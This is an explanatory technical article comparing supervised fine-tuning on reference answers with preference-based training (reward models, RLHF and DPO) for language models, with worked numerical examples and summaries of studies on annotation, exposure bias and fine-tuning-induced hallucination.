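# How training on human preferences instead of reference answers changes what a model optimises

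## What people can be asked to provide when they train a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text and generates text by drawing words according to those probabilities. Developers first train it on a large amount of text, much of it from the internet. After this training, the model can continue almost any document but often fails to do what a user asks, so developers train it further on labels from people. These people are called annotators, or labelers in many papers, and what they are asked to produce is called the annotation target.

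Developers have mostly asked annotators for one of two kinds of label. An annotator can write the answer that the model should give, which is called a reference answer, demonstration or gold answer. Or an annotator can read two answers to the same prompt and judge which is better, which is called a comparison or preference label. Developers can use either kind with the same prompts and the same model, but the training objectives differ, and the resulting models can behave differently.

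### One post and five labels

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes an example from its data, a post on Reddit's dating-advice forum. A 20-year-old man has his first ever date the next day, with a girl he met at a festival. They will cycle to the beach, but the weather rules out swimming. He is nervous and excited, and would like tips. The task is to summarise the post in fewer than 48 tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Annotators could label the post in at least five ways.

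| Label | What the annotator does | What the dataset keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Written summary | Reads the post and writes a summary | The post and the summary |
| Choice | Reads two summaries and picks the better one | The post, the preferred summary and the rejected one |
| Score | Reads one summary and grades it from 1 to 7 | The post, the summary and a number |
| Ranking | Puts several summaries in order | The post and an ordered list |
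| Corrected draft | Edits a summary to improve it | The post, the draft and the edited version |

This post already has a written summary. Reddit users often end a long post with a "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read), and this man's begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified". "Terrified" is stronger than anything in the post, where he admits only to being a bit scared, and a model trained on the summary is trained on that word too. Most tasks don't come with ready-made answers, so developers have to pay people to write them. The AI company OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and judge outputs for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The demonstration set covered about 13,000 training prompts, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

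Annotators can compare answers without writing one themselves. In work by Stiennon and colleagues, two models of the same size summarised the beach post. One left out that this was a first date, while the other opened with it and added the bicycles and the nerves. An annotator would only need to pick the better summary, but the labelers on that project did more. Before they saw a post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which brought ambiguities to light. They then marked on a nine-point scale how sure they were that one summary was better. The training loss used only which summary they preferred. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same reduction to a binary signal in early work at the AI company Anthropic, where annotators had used an eight-point scale.

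As Lambert points out, a preferred answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and every answer shown may be wrong. Stiennon and colleagues give an example, chosen for its difficulty, in which labelers compared two summaries of a post by a bride-to-be who dreads shopping for a dress without her mother. The first summary inaccurately claimed that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The second was accurate but reduced the post to a fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four labelers preferred the inaccurate summary and three preferred the accurate one. The project usually collected only one label per pair, so the dataset would not usually show that labelers disagreed about a pair like this.

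People can score a single answer without comparing it to another. Stiennon and colleagues had people rate overall quality on a scale where 1 meant terrible, 4 meant acceptable with much room for improvement, and 7 meant excellent. They used these scores to evaluate finished models, but trained the models on comparisons. They preferred comparisons for training because people in early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) had struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores.

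When people rank several answers to a prompt, they provide many comparisons after reading the prompt once. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt are far from independent, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model trained on them overfit in a single pass. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the team fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. Ziegler and colleagues asked annotators only to pick the best of four texts, which establishes that the chosen text was preferred to the other three but not how those three ranked.

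People can be asked to correct a model's draft, which involves both writing and judging. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make minimal edits to improve summaries, then tested whether a learned score would favour the edited versions. A developer could also train on the edited text as a reference answer, or on the draft and the edit together as a comparison. In its public account of the project, OpenAI listed edits, demonstrations and written explanations as kinds of feedback it was exploring. Chatbots in everyday use also collect much less detailed feedback, a thumbs up or down on a single answer.

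Outsiders can inspect little of this material. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

### From labels to training

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The model in training is the policy, $\pi$, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever selects actions. At each step it gives every candidate token a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens so far. The product of these token probabilities is the probability of the whole answer:

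$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Such products are tiny. If each token of a 30-token summary has probability 0.8, the summary has a probability of about 0.0012. The formulas therefore use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a reference answer $y^*$ and adjusts the policy to raise its log-probability, token by token:

$$\log \pi(y^* \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

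Developers usually use comparisons to train a reward model, a function $r(x, y)$ that gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single score. They take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a number, and train it to score preferred answers above rejected ones. The training usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of one answer being preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries.

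Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to raise the expected score, $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)]$. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores the finished text, and the algorithm shifts probability towards answers that score well. Annotators supply no text at this stage. InstructGPT's dataset for this step held 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means fitting a reward model to human judgments and then training the policy to score well on it.

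The policy begins as a copy of some existing model, the starting model $\pi_0$. In the summarisation work and in InstructGPT this was a model that had already gone through SFT, so reference answers had shaped it before any comparison did. Training also charges the policy for moving away from its starting model:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

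The weight $\beta$ controls how strongly the KL penalty discourages changes to the model, and a small $\beta$ allows large ones. The penalty can also add requirements to the policy's objective that annotators don't judge. In one set of experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked annotators to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### Why the order matters in a KL divergence

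KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because it averages over $P$ alone, so swapping the two distributions changes its value.

Suppose that a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. Distribution $P$ gives each a probability of 0.5, while $Q$ gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. With natural logarithms:

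$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = 0.5 \ln \tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln \tfrac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = 0.9 \ln \tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

The gap between $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ widens as $Q$ becomes more lopsided. When $Q$'s probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the two values are about 1.61 and 0.64. If $Q$ gives B zero probability, $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is infinite, because B still comes up half the time under $P$. $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is only $\ln 2$, about 0.69, because an answer that never comes up under $Q$ adds nothing to an average over $Q$.

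The KL penalty in RLHF, weighted by $\beta$, averages over the trained policy's answers. It is therefore larger when training makes a rare answer common than when training removes a common one. If the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, a policy that gives only A incurs a penalty of $0.69\beta$. If the starting model gives B once in a hundred times and A otherwise, a policy that gives B half the time incurs a penalty of $1.61\beta$.

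### Two meanings of "reference"

Stiennon and colleagues use "reference summaries" to mean summaries written by people. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, uses "reference policy", $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to mean the starting model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses "reference model" for the same thing, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses "reference policy".

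A reference answer is one text written by one person, whereas a reference policy is a probability distribution over every text the model could write. "Training keeps the policy close to the reference" could therefore mean that the policy's summaries resemble the TL;DR or that its probabilities stay near their starting values, and a policy can do either without the other. Calling $\pi_0$ the starting model instead of the reference policy avoids this ambiguity.

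### Where comparisons came from

The modern use of comparisons began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach behaviours that a person can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate. For example, a person can't physically demonstrate a backflip for a one-legged simulated robot, and it is hard to write a formula that rewards one.

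In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", annotators watched two clips of one to two seconds each and chose the better one, declared a tie, or said that they could not compare them. The database gave all the weight to the winner, or half to each clip for a tie, and left out pairs that annotators could not compare. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. A reward model was trained on these judgements while the policy was trained to maximise the reward it predicted, and annotators kept receiving new clips of the policy's latest behaviour. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a robot could perform repeated backflips and land upright. On eight standard robotics tasks, a policy trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained with the true reward.

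The Atari results show that human comparisons can depart from a game's official goal. In the racing game Enduro, random exploration seldom gets a car past its rivals, so a standard algorithm trained on the game's own reward learned slowly. Annotators also favoured clips in which the car only made progress towards overtaking, and the policy trained on their judgments did better. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because very short clips of that game are hard to judge. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

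Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text in 2019, using as few as 5,000 human choices for the style tasks, and Stiennon and colleagues applied it to Reddit summaries at larger scale a year later. The original argument for comparisons is weaker for text, because people can write reference answers for many prompts. Reddit posters, for example, had already summarised their own posts. One argument that still applies is that telling a good answer from a bad one is, in Lambert's view, far easier than producing a good one. Stiennon and colleagues add that a model that imitates human text well may still not write the summaries that people judge best. This can only be right if training on written answers optimises the model for a different target than training on choices between two answers.

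## Training a model to match reference answers

Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of each reference answer. Training software minimises a loss, so developers flip the sign and minimise the negative log-likelihood. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the share of writers who would answer prompt $x$ with the text $y$. The average loss for that prompt is:

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[-\log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

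Adding and subtracting $\log p(y \mid x)$ inside the average splits the loss in two:

$$L(\pi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[-\log p(y \mid x)]}_{H(p)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)}$$

The first term, the entropy $H(p)$, measures how much the writers' answers vary, and training the model can't change it. Minimising the loss therefore minimises the KL divergence from the writers' distribution to the model's. The ideal model gives every answer exactly as often as people write it, regardless of how good the answer is.

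The average runs over the writers' answers because developers can collect texts from people but don't know the probability that people would write any given text. The blog post *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025) proves that, within a broad family of divergences, this divergence is the only one whose gradient can be estimated from such samples alone.

### Three summaries

Suppose people are asked to summarise a post, and each writes one of three summaries. A makes up 0.6 of their summaries, B 0.3 and C 0.1, and judges think C is best. The table gives the loss for four policies, using natural logarithms.

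| Policy | A | B | C | Loss | KL from the writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitation | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| All three equally | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| Mostly C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.09 | 1.20 |
| Only C | 0 | 0 | 1 | infinite | infinite |

A policy that imitates the references perfectly produces summaries A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so a user gets C, the best summary, one time in ten. The policy that produces C most of the time would please the judges far more, but its loss is more than twice as high.

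Developers can also change how they draw text from a trained model. Stiennon and colleagues evaluated their models at temperature 0, which means always taking the most probable next token, because this worked better than drawing at random. If each summary were a single token, the perfect imitator would then always write A, the most common summary, even though judges prefer another.

Real models never match the writers exactly, and the direction of the KL divergence affects how they fall short. If a policy keeps the writers' proportions but puts 8% of its probability on gibberish, the loss rises by only 0.08. If it instead cuts the probability of C from 0.1 to 0.001 and divides the freed probability proportionally between A and B, the loss rises by 0.37. Training on references therefore favours a model that covers everything people write, even if it also produces some text that nobody would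 write.

### Errors that cost the same

Stiennon and colleagues name three causes of the gap between this objective and good summaries. One is that the loss treats important and unimportant errors alike. The Reddit poster's own summary of his date says he is "going to the beach". Suppose a model gives "beach" a probability of 0.7 at that point. The loss for the token is $-\ln 0.7$, about 0.36, whether the other 0.3 goes to "seaside", which would do no harm, or to "cinema", which would be false.

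With unlimited data and a perfect fit, this problem would disappear, because people summarising that post would write "seaside" more often than "cinema". But in practice models don't fit the data perfectly, and a model can reduce its loss as much by choosing better synonyms as by making up fewer facts.

Weak references are another cause. The loss pulls probability towards every text in the dataset, including the careless ones. If a poster wrote "terrified" where "nervous" would have been more accurate, a model that gives more probability to "nervous" has a higher loss. When labelers rated summaries for overall quality, they gave full marks to 23% of the posters' own summaries and to 20% of those from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate them, so the model had roughly reached the posters' standard. Stiennon and colleagues had already cut the dataset from about 3 million posts to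 123,169, using filters that included a list of suitable forums and a length limit. Such filters change the distribution that the model matches, but they don't select the better of two summaries of the same post.

### The model's own mistakes

The remaining cause is a mismatch between training and use, which researchers call exposure bias. In training, the model predicts each token of a reference from the writer's preceding tokens, whereas in use it predicts from text it has generated itself. After one odd choice, the text may no longer resemble the training data, and the next prediction may be worse.

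A simple calculation shows how bad this could get. Suppose that the model makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each token as long as the text so far is free of mistakes, and that in the worst case every token after the first mistake is also wrong. A first mistake at token $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens then spoils $T - t + 1$ tokens, and the expected number of wrong tokens is at most:

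$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

The bound grows with the square of the length. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, a 30-token summary contains at most 0.47 wrong tokens on average and a 300-token answer at most 45. If earlier mistakes did not cause later ones, the averages would be 0.03 and 0.3.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, trace the quadratic bound to Ross and Bagnell (2010), who showed that a system with only three states can reach it. But they argue that the bound is too pessimistic for training with the log-likelihood, because it starts from a count of wrong steps, whereas the log-likelihood constrains whole answers. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, illustrates this. If the KL divergence over whole answers is 0.02, the probability of any type of answer differs between the writers and the model by at most $\sqrt{0.02/2}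 = 0.1$. So if 1% of the writers' answers contradict themselves, at most 11% of the model's do, however long the answers are.

This reassurance holds only if the model can represent the expert's behaviour, and the strongest results are for experts who always act the same way in the same situation. Writers don't act this way, and for experts who vary, Foster and colleagues find that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when rewards add up over the steps. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, imitators did no worse on longer tasks. Length also made little difference in a simplified language task, although those results were less clear.

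In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi and Block (2025) study what happens when no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert. They find that the trained model's shortfall relative to the best model in its class does grow with length. A more robust version of next-token prediction limits the growth to roughly linear, and no objective of that kind can do better. A model that imitates many writers of varying skill probably can't reproduce them exactly, so this is likely the more realistic case.

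In robotics, the usual remedy is to let the learner act and have the expert label the situations it gets into. A car that has drifted towards the kerb can then learn to steer back. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that this argument carries over to text, because a language model can't take back a token unless someone gives it a way to backtrack. A model that writes out its reasoning at length can correct an earlier claim later, but a false claim in a 48-token summary stays there. Swamy and colleagues accept that training on a model's own outputs tends to work better in practice, but look for a different explanation.

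### References that contain facts the model does not know

A writer may also know facts that the model hasn't learned. Leo Gao's post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) explains why imitation then teaches the model to guess. A person who knows a fact states it without hedging or looking it up. A model that imitates this person learns to sound equally confident about facts it lacks, so the best it can do is state a plausible guess without marking it as one. Conversely, a model that has learned more than its writers is trained to answer as if it hadn't.

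Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the idea on Google's PaLM 2, using short factual questions, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). Before fine-tuning the model, they asked it each question many times, varying the example questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. When asked "Where is Benedict located?", for example, the model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but the reference answer was Hubbard County. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

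The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy was best after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and stopping there meant the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and accuracy had dropped in proportion to their number. Between those two points, a model trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5% to 25.8% on the test, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly. The damage extended to types of question not in the training data, which Gekhman and colleagues took as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving ungrounded answers.

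They also replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know". In a dataset where half the facts were unknown, this raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8%. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 43% to about 36%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

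Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later found the same effect but disputed its cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, two families of open models. Accuracy on known facts outside the training data fell by about 15 percentage points as the models learned new facts, but held steady when the training data contained only known ones. They then invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", built from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. Training on a million facts about places with realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points, compared with no more than 4 points for the same number of facts about places with random identifiers.

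If the model were simply learning to guess, both kinds of name should have done similar damage. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things. When they penalised the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier snapshot, the loss shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. But they count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get the question right, so their experiment is weaker evidence about whether a model learns to answer questions when it never knew the answer.

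There is some evidence that unfamiliar examples in the training data affect how a model answers unfamiliar questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which models answered such questions the way those examples did. In *Stick to What You Know* (2026), Becker, Kemmler and colleagues studied longer answers. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, varying only which factual claims they left in the answers, and then asked for biographies of 500 people.

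| Known claims, as a share of the factual claims in the training answers | Refusals out of 500 | Claims supported by Wikipedia, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three datasets contained the same number of refusals, yet the model trained only on known claims refused far more often. Learning when to guess explains this difference better than interference between similar facts, which does not obviously explain it, though both accounts can be right. The experiment covers one model and one dataset, and the answers with more known claims were also somewhat longer.

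### The case for a few good references

Developers might avoid most of these faults by choosing better reference answers, but this requires the same judgment that annotators make when they compare answers. In the example with three summaries, deleting every copy of A and B would produce a model that always writes C, but the curator would first have to recognise that C is better.

The best-known evidence for curation is LIMA, a model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned in 2023 on only about 1,000 carefully chosen examples. It was competitive with other assistants of the time. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities before fine-tuning, which then mainly teaches it a style. Evidence from Meta's Llama 2, released the same year, also supports using good references. Answers from the version trained on annotators' references scored close to those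 from the later RLHF versions, at least according to Meta's own reward models.

Gekhman and colleagues partly agree, since they found that fine-tuning mostly taught their model to use knowledge it already had. But fine-tuning also taught more than style. With the format unchanged, training on facts the model sometimes got right produced 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right.

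Becker and colleagues recommend curating reference answers for the particular model being trained. They started with 3,468 answers written by volunteers and used GPT-5 mini to split them into separate claims. They then asked the untrained model five questions about each factual claim and had it answer each question twice. They kept the claim if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one. GPT-5 mini then rewrote each answer without its rejected claims, or replaced the whole answer with a refusal if too little remained. About 79% of the factual claims survived.

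After training on these rewritten answers, 56.2% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported, compared with 36.0% after training on the original answers and 34.4% after training on Tülu 3, a much larger public collection of references. Training on references written by the untrained model, which should also stay within its knowledge, did not help, with 34.0% of claims supported. For a different model, OLMo 3, training on rewritten answers led to 82.7% supported claims about a wide range of topics, compared with 78.5% for the developers' own version, which had gone through preference training (DPO) and further reinforcement learning. The developers' version did better on biographies, with 51.8% against 47.3%.

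On tests of coding, mathematics, following instructions and common misconceptions, curation did not make up for a small dataset. The Qwen model trained on rewritten answers averaged 68.9%, compared with 69.8% for training on the original answers and 74.2% for Tülu 3. Much of its gain in accuracy also came from making fewer claims. It declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies and made about half as many supported claims in total as the model trained on the original answers. It also refused 30 of the 541 instruction-following prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

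## Training a model on comparisons between answers

Suppose judges compare the three summaries A, B and C two at a time. They pick C over A in 88% of comparisons, C over B in 73% and B over A in 73%. These figures do not depend on how often people write each summary.

### Scores from choices

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, makes the chance of winning a logistic function of the difference between the two answers' scores:

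$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, an answer that leads by one point wins 73% of comparisons, and an answer that leads by two points wins 88%. Scores of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C therefore reproduce all three of the judges' percentages.

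Some sets of judgments don't fit this model. A one-point lead means odds of $e$ to 1, about 2.7 to 1, and the odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If B beats A and C beats B at those odds, C must beat A at $e^2$ to 1, or 88% of the time. No scores could reproduce the judgments if C beat A only 60% of the time, or if most judges preferred B to A, C to B and A to C. In such cases, training finds the scores that fit the judgments most closely.

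A reward model learns its scores by minimising this loss, where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one:

$$L(r) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)\big]$$

This loss is a negative log-likelihood, as in supervised fine-tuning, but it measures how well the model predicts judges' choices instead of writers' words. Swamy and colleagues point out that it is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

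Suppose C wins 88 of 100 comparisons with A. If the reward model scores C two points above A, the training loss is 0.13 for each comparison C wins and 2.13 for each one it loses, an average of 0.37. With a five-point lead, the training loss is almost zero for each win but 5.01 for each defeat, and the average rises to 0.61. The average is lowest when the predicted win rate equals the observed one, at a lead of almost exactly two points.

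Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, because the constant cancels:

$$\big(r(x, y^+) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x, y^-) + c(x)\big) = r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)$$

Adding the same constant to every score does not change how well the scores fit the judgments, so 100, 101 and 102 would fit as well as 0, 1 and 2. Judges could give the same percentages for three excellent summaries or three poor ones, and the reward model's scores would not distinguish the two cases. The constant can also differ between prompts, so scores from different prompts are not comparable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) therefore recommends checking a reward model on comparisons not used in training, rather than reading its raw scores as a measure of quality.

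Multiplying the scores does change the predicted win rates. Doubling them would imply that C beats A in 98% of comparisons. The gap between two answers' scores therefore reflects how consistently judges choose one over the other, not how much better they think it is. A small improvement that everyone notices produces a larger gap than a big improvement that a third of judges dislike.

### The best policy for a set of scores

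Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that maximises $J(\pi)$, the expected score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. Without this penalty, the best policy would always write C. The penalty prevents this collapse onto a single answer and also keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, as *Direct Preference Optimization* explains.

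The optimum has an exact formula. For a fixed prompt, define a new distribution by multiplying each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and dividing by the total $Z$, so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

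Substituting this into the objective makes $\pi_0$ cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

In this example, the starting model is the perfect imitator, which writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies these by 1, $e$ and $e^2$, which gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing each by their total, 2.15, gives the new probabilities. The table shows the same calculation for other values of $\beta$.

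| Policy | A | B | C | Expected score | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| $\beta = 2$ | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

With $\beta = 0.5$, the model becomes most likely to produce the summary that people write least often, and its imitation loss rises from 0.90 to 2.01.

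Judges prefer C, but with $\beta = 1$ the most likely summary is B. B starts out three times as likely as C, and C's one-point lead multiplies its probability relative to B's by only 2.7. C overtakes B once $\beta$ falls below about 0.91. The trained policy is therefore a compromise between what judges prefer and what the starting model already tended to write, and a developer controls the balance by choosing $\beta$.

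In practice, developers subtract the penalty from each answer's score, so the algorithm maximises $r(y) - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$. This net score falls as the policy writes the answer more often. At the optimum for $\beta = 0.5$, all three summaries have a net score of 1.06, so shifting probability between them gains nothing.

Imitation favours covering everything people write, even if the model also produces some gibberish. Reinforcement learning on scores favours avoiding bad answers because, as the last form of the objective shows, it minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which averages over the policy's own answers instead of the writers'. If a policy drops an answer that should have a probability of 0.1 and shares that probability among the others in proportion, the divergence is only 0.11. If the policy instead puts 8% of its probability on gibberish that the target produces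 one time in a million, the divergence is 0.83, about ten times as much as under imitation.

### Answers the starting model does not give

If the starting model gives an answer zero probability, multiplying that probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ leaves it at zero, however high the answer's score. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty therefore redistributes probability among answers the starting model could already produce.

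Real language models give every sequence of tokens some probability, but it can be extremely small. Suppose a fourth summary, D, is better than the other three and the starting model writes it one time in a billion. With $\beta = 0.5$, D would need a score of about 11.2 to become as likely as C, which means judges would have to prefer it to C in 9,999 of every 10,000 comparisons. The policy would also have to write D during training before the reward model could score it, which is unlikely at those odds.

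Training on reference answers doesn't have this limitation. If a person writes D and a developer trains the model on it, the loss is large because the model assigns D a low probability, and training raises that probability directly.

### Training on comparisons without a reward model

The formula for the score in terms of the optimal policy is the basis of direct preference optimisation (DPO). On its own it is not much use, because $Z$ is a sum over every text the model could write. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z$ is the same for both answers:

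$$r(y^+) - r(y^-) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}$$

The worked example confirms this. With $\beta = 0.5$, C's probability rose from 0.10 to 0.66 and A's fell from 0.60 to 0.07. Multiplying the logarithm of each new-to-old probability ratio by $\beta$ gives 0.94 for C and −1.06 for A. The difference is 2, which matches C's initial lead over A in the judges' scores. A developer could recover those scores, up to a constant, from the two models' probabilities alone.

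DPO puts this difference into the reward-model loss and replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy in training:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The policy is now its own reward model, with an implicit score $\hat r(y) = \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ that measures how much training has raised or lowered an answer's probability. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that, under mild assumptions, any scores that fit a Bradley-Terry model can be written in this form, up to a constant for each prompt. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF reach the same policy in an idealised setting.

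The gradient of the loss for one comparison shows how DPO differs from imitation:

$$-\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(y^-) - \hat r(y^+)\big)\Big[\nabla \log \pi(y^+) - \nabla \log \pi(y^-)\Big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the first term in the brackets raises the log-probability of the preferred answer, as supervised fine-tuning on that answer would. The second term lowers the log-probability of the rejected answer, which supervised fine-tuning would not use.

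The factor in front controls the size of the update. It is 0.5 at the start, when both implicit scores are zero. It falls to 0.12 when the preferred answer leads by two points and rises to 0.88 when the rejected answer leads by two. Without this factor, training would keep lowering the probability of rejected answers with the same force, however unlikely they had become. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports experiments in which an unweighted version could cause the model to degenerate.

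The factor also explains where training stops. In 100 comparisons of C with A, 88 updates favour C and 12 favour A. When C leads by two points, each of the 88 updates has a weight of 0.12 and each of the 12 has a weight of 0.88, so the two groups cancel. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows more generally that DPO raises an answer's probability when it wins more of its comparisons than the current policy implies.

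### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends on how the two answers' probabilities change relative to each other, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely. For example, training on the single comparison "C is better than A" could move the policy's probabilities for A, B and C from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.01, 0.94 and 0.05. C is now half as likely as before, but A is sixty times less likely, so with $\beta = 0.5$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.17. Almost all the probability has gone to B, which was not in the comparison.

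Researchers often see this pattern. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the preferred answer's log-probability rose slowly at first and then declined, while the rejected answer's fell throughout. In *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), both log-probabilities fell when a small model, Pythia-410M, was trained on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, and probability shifted towards outputs that were already highly probable.

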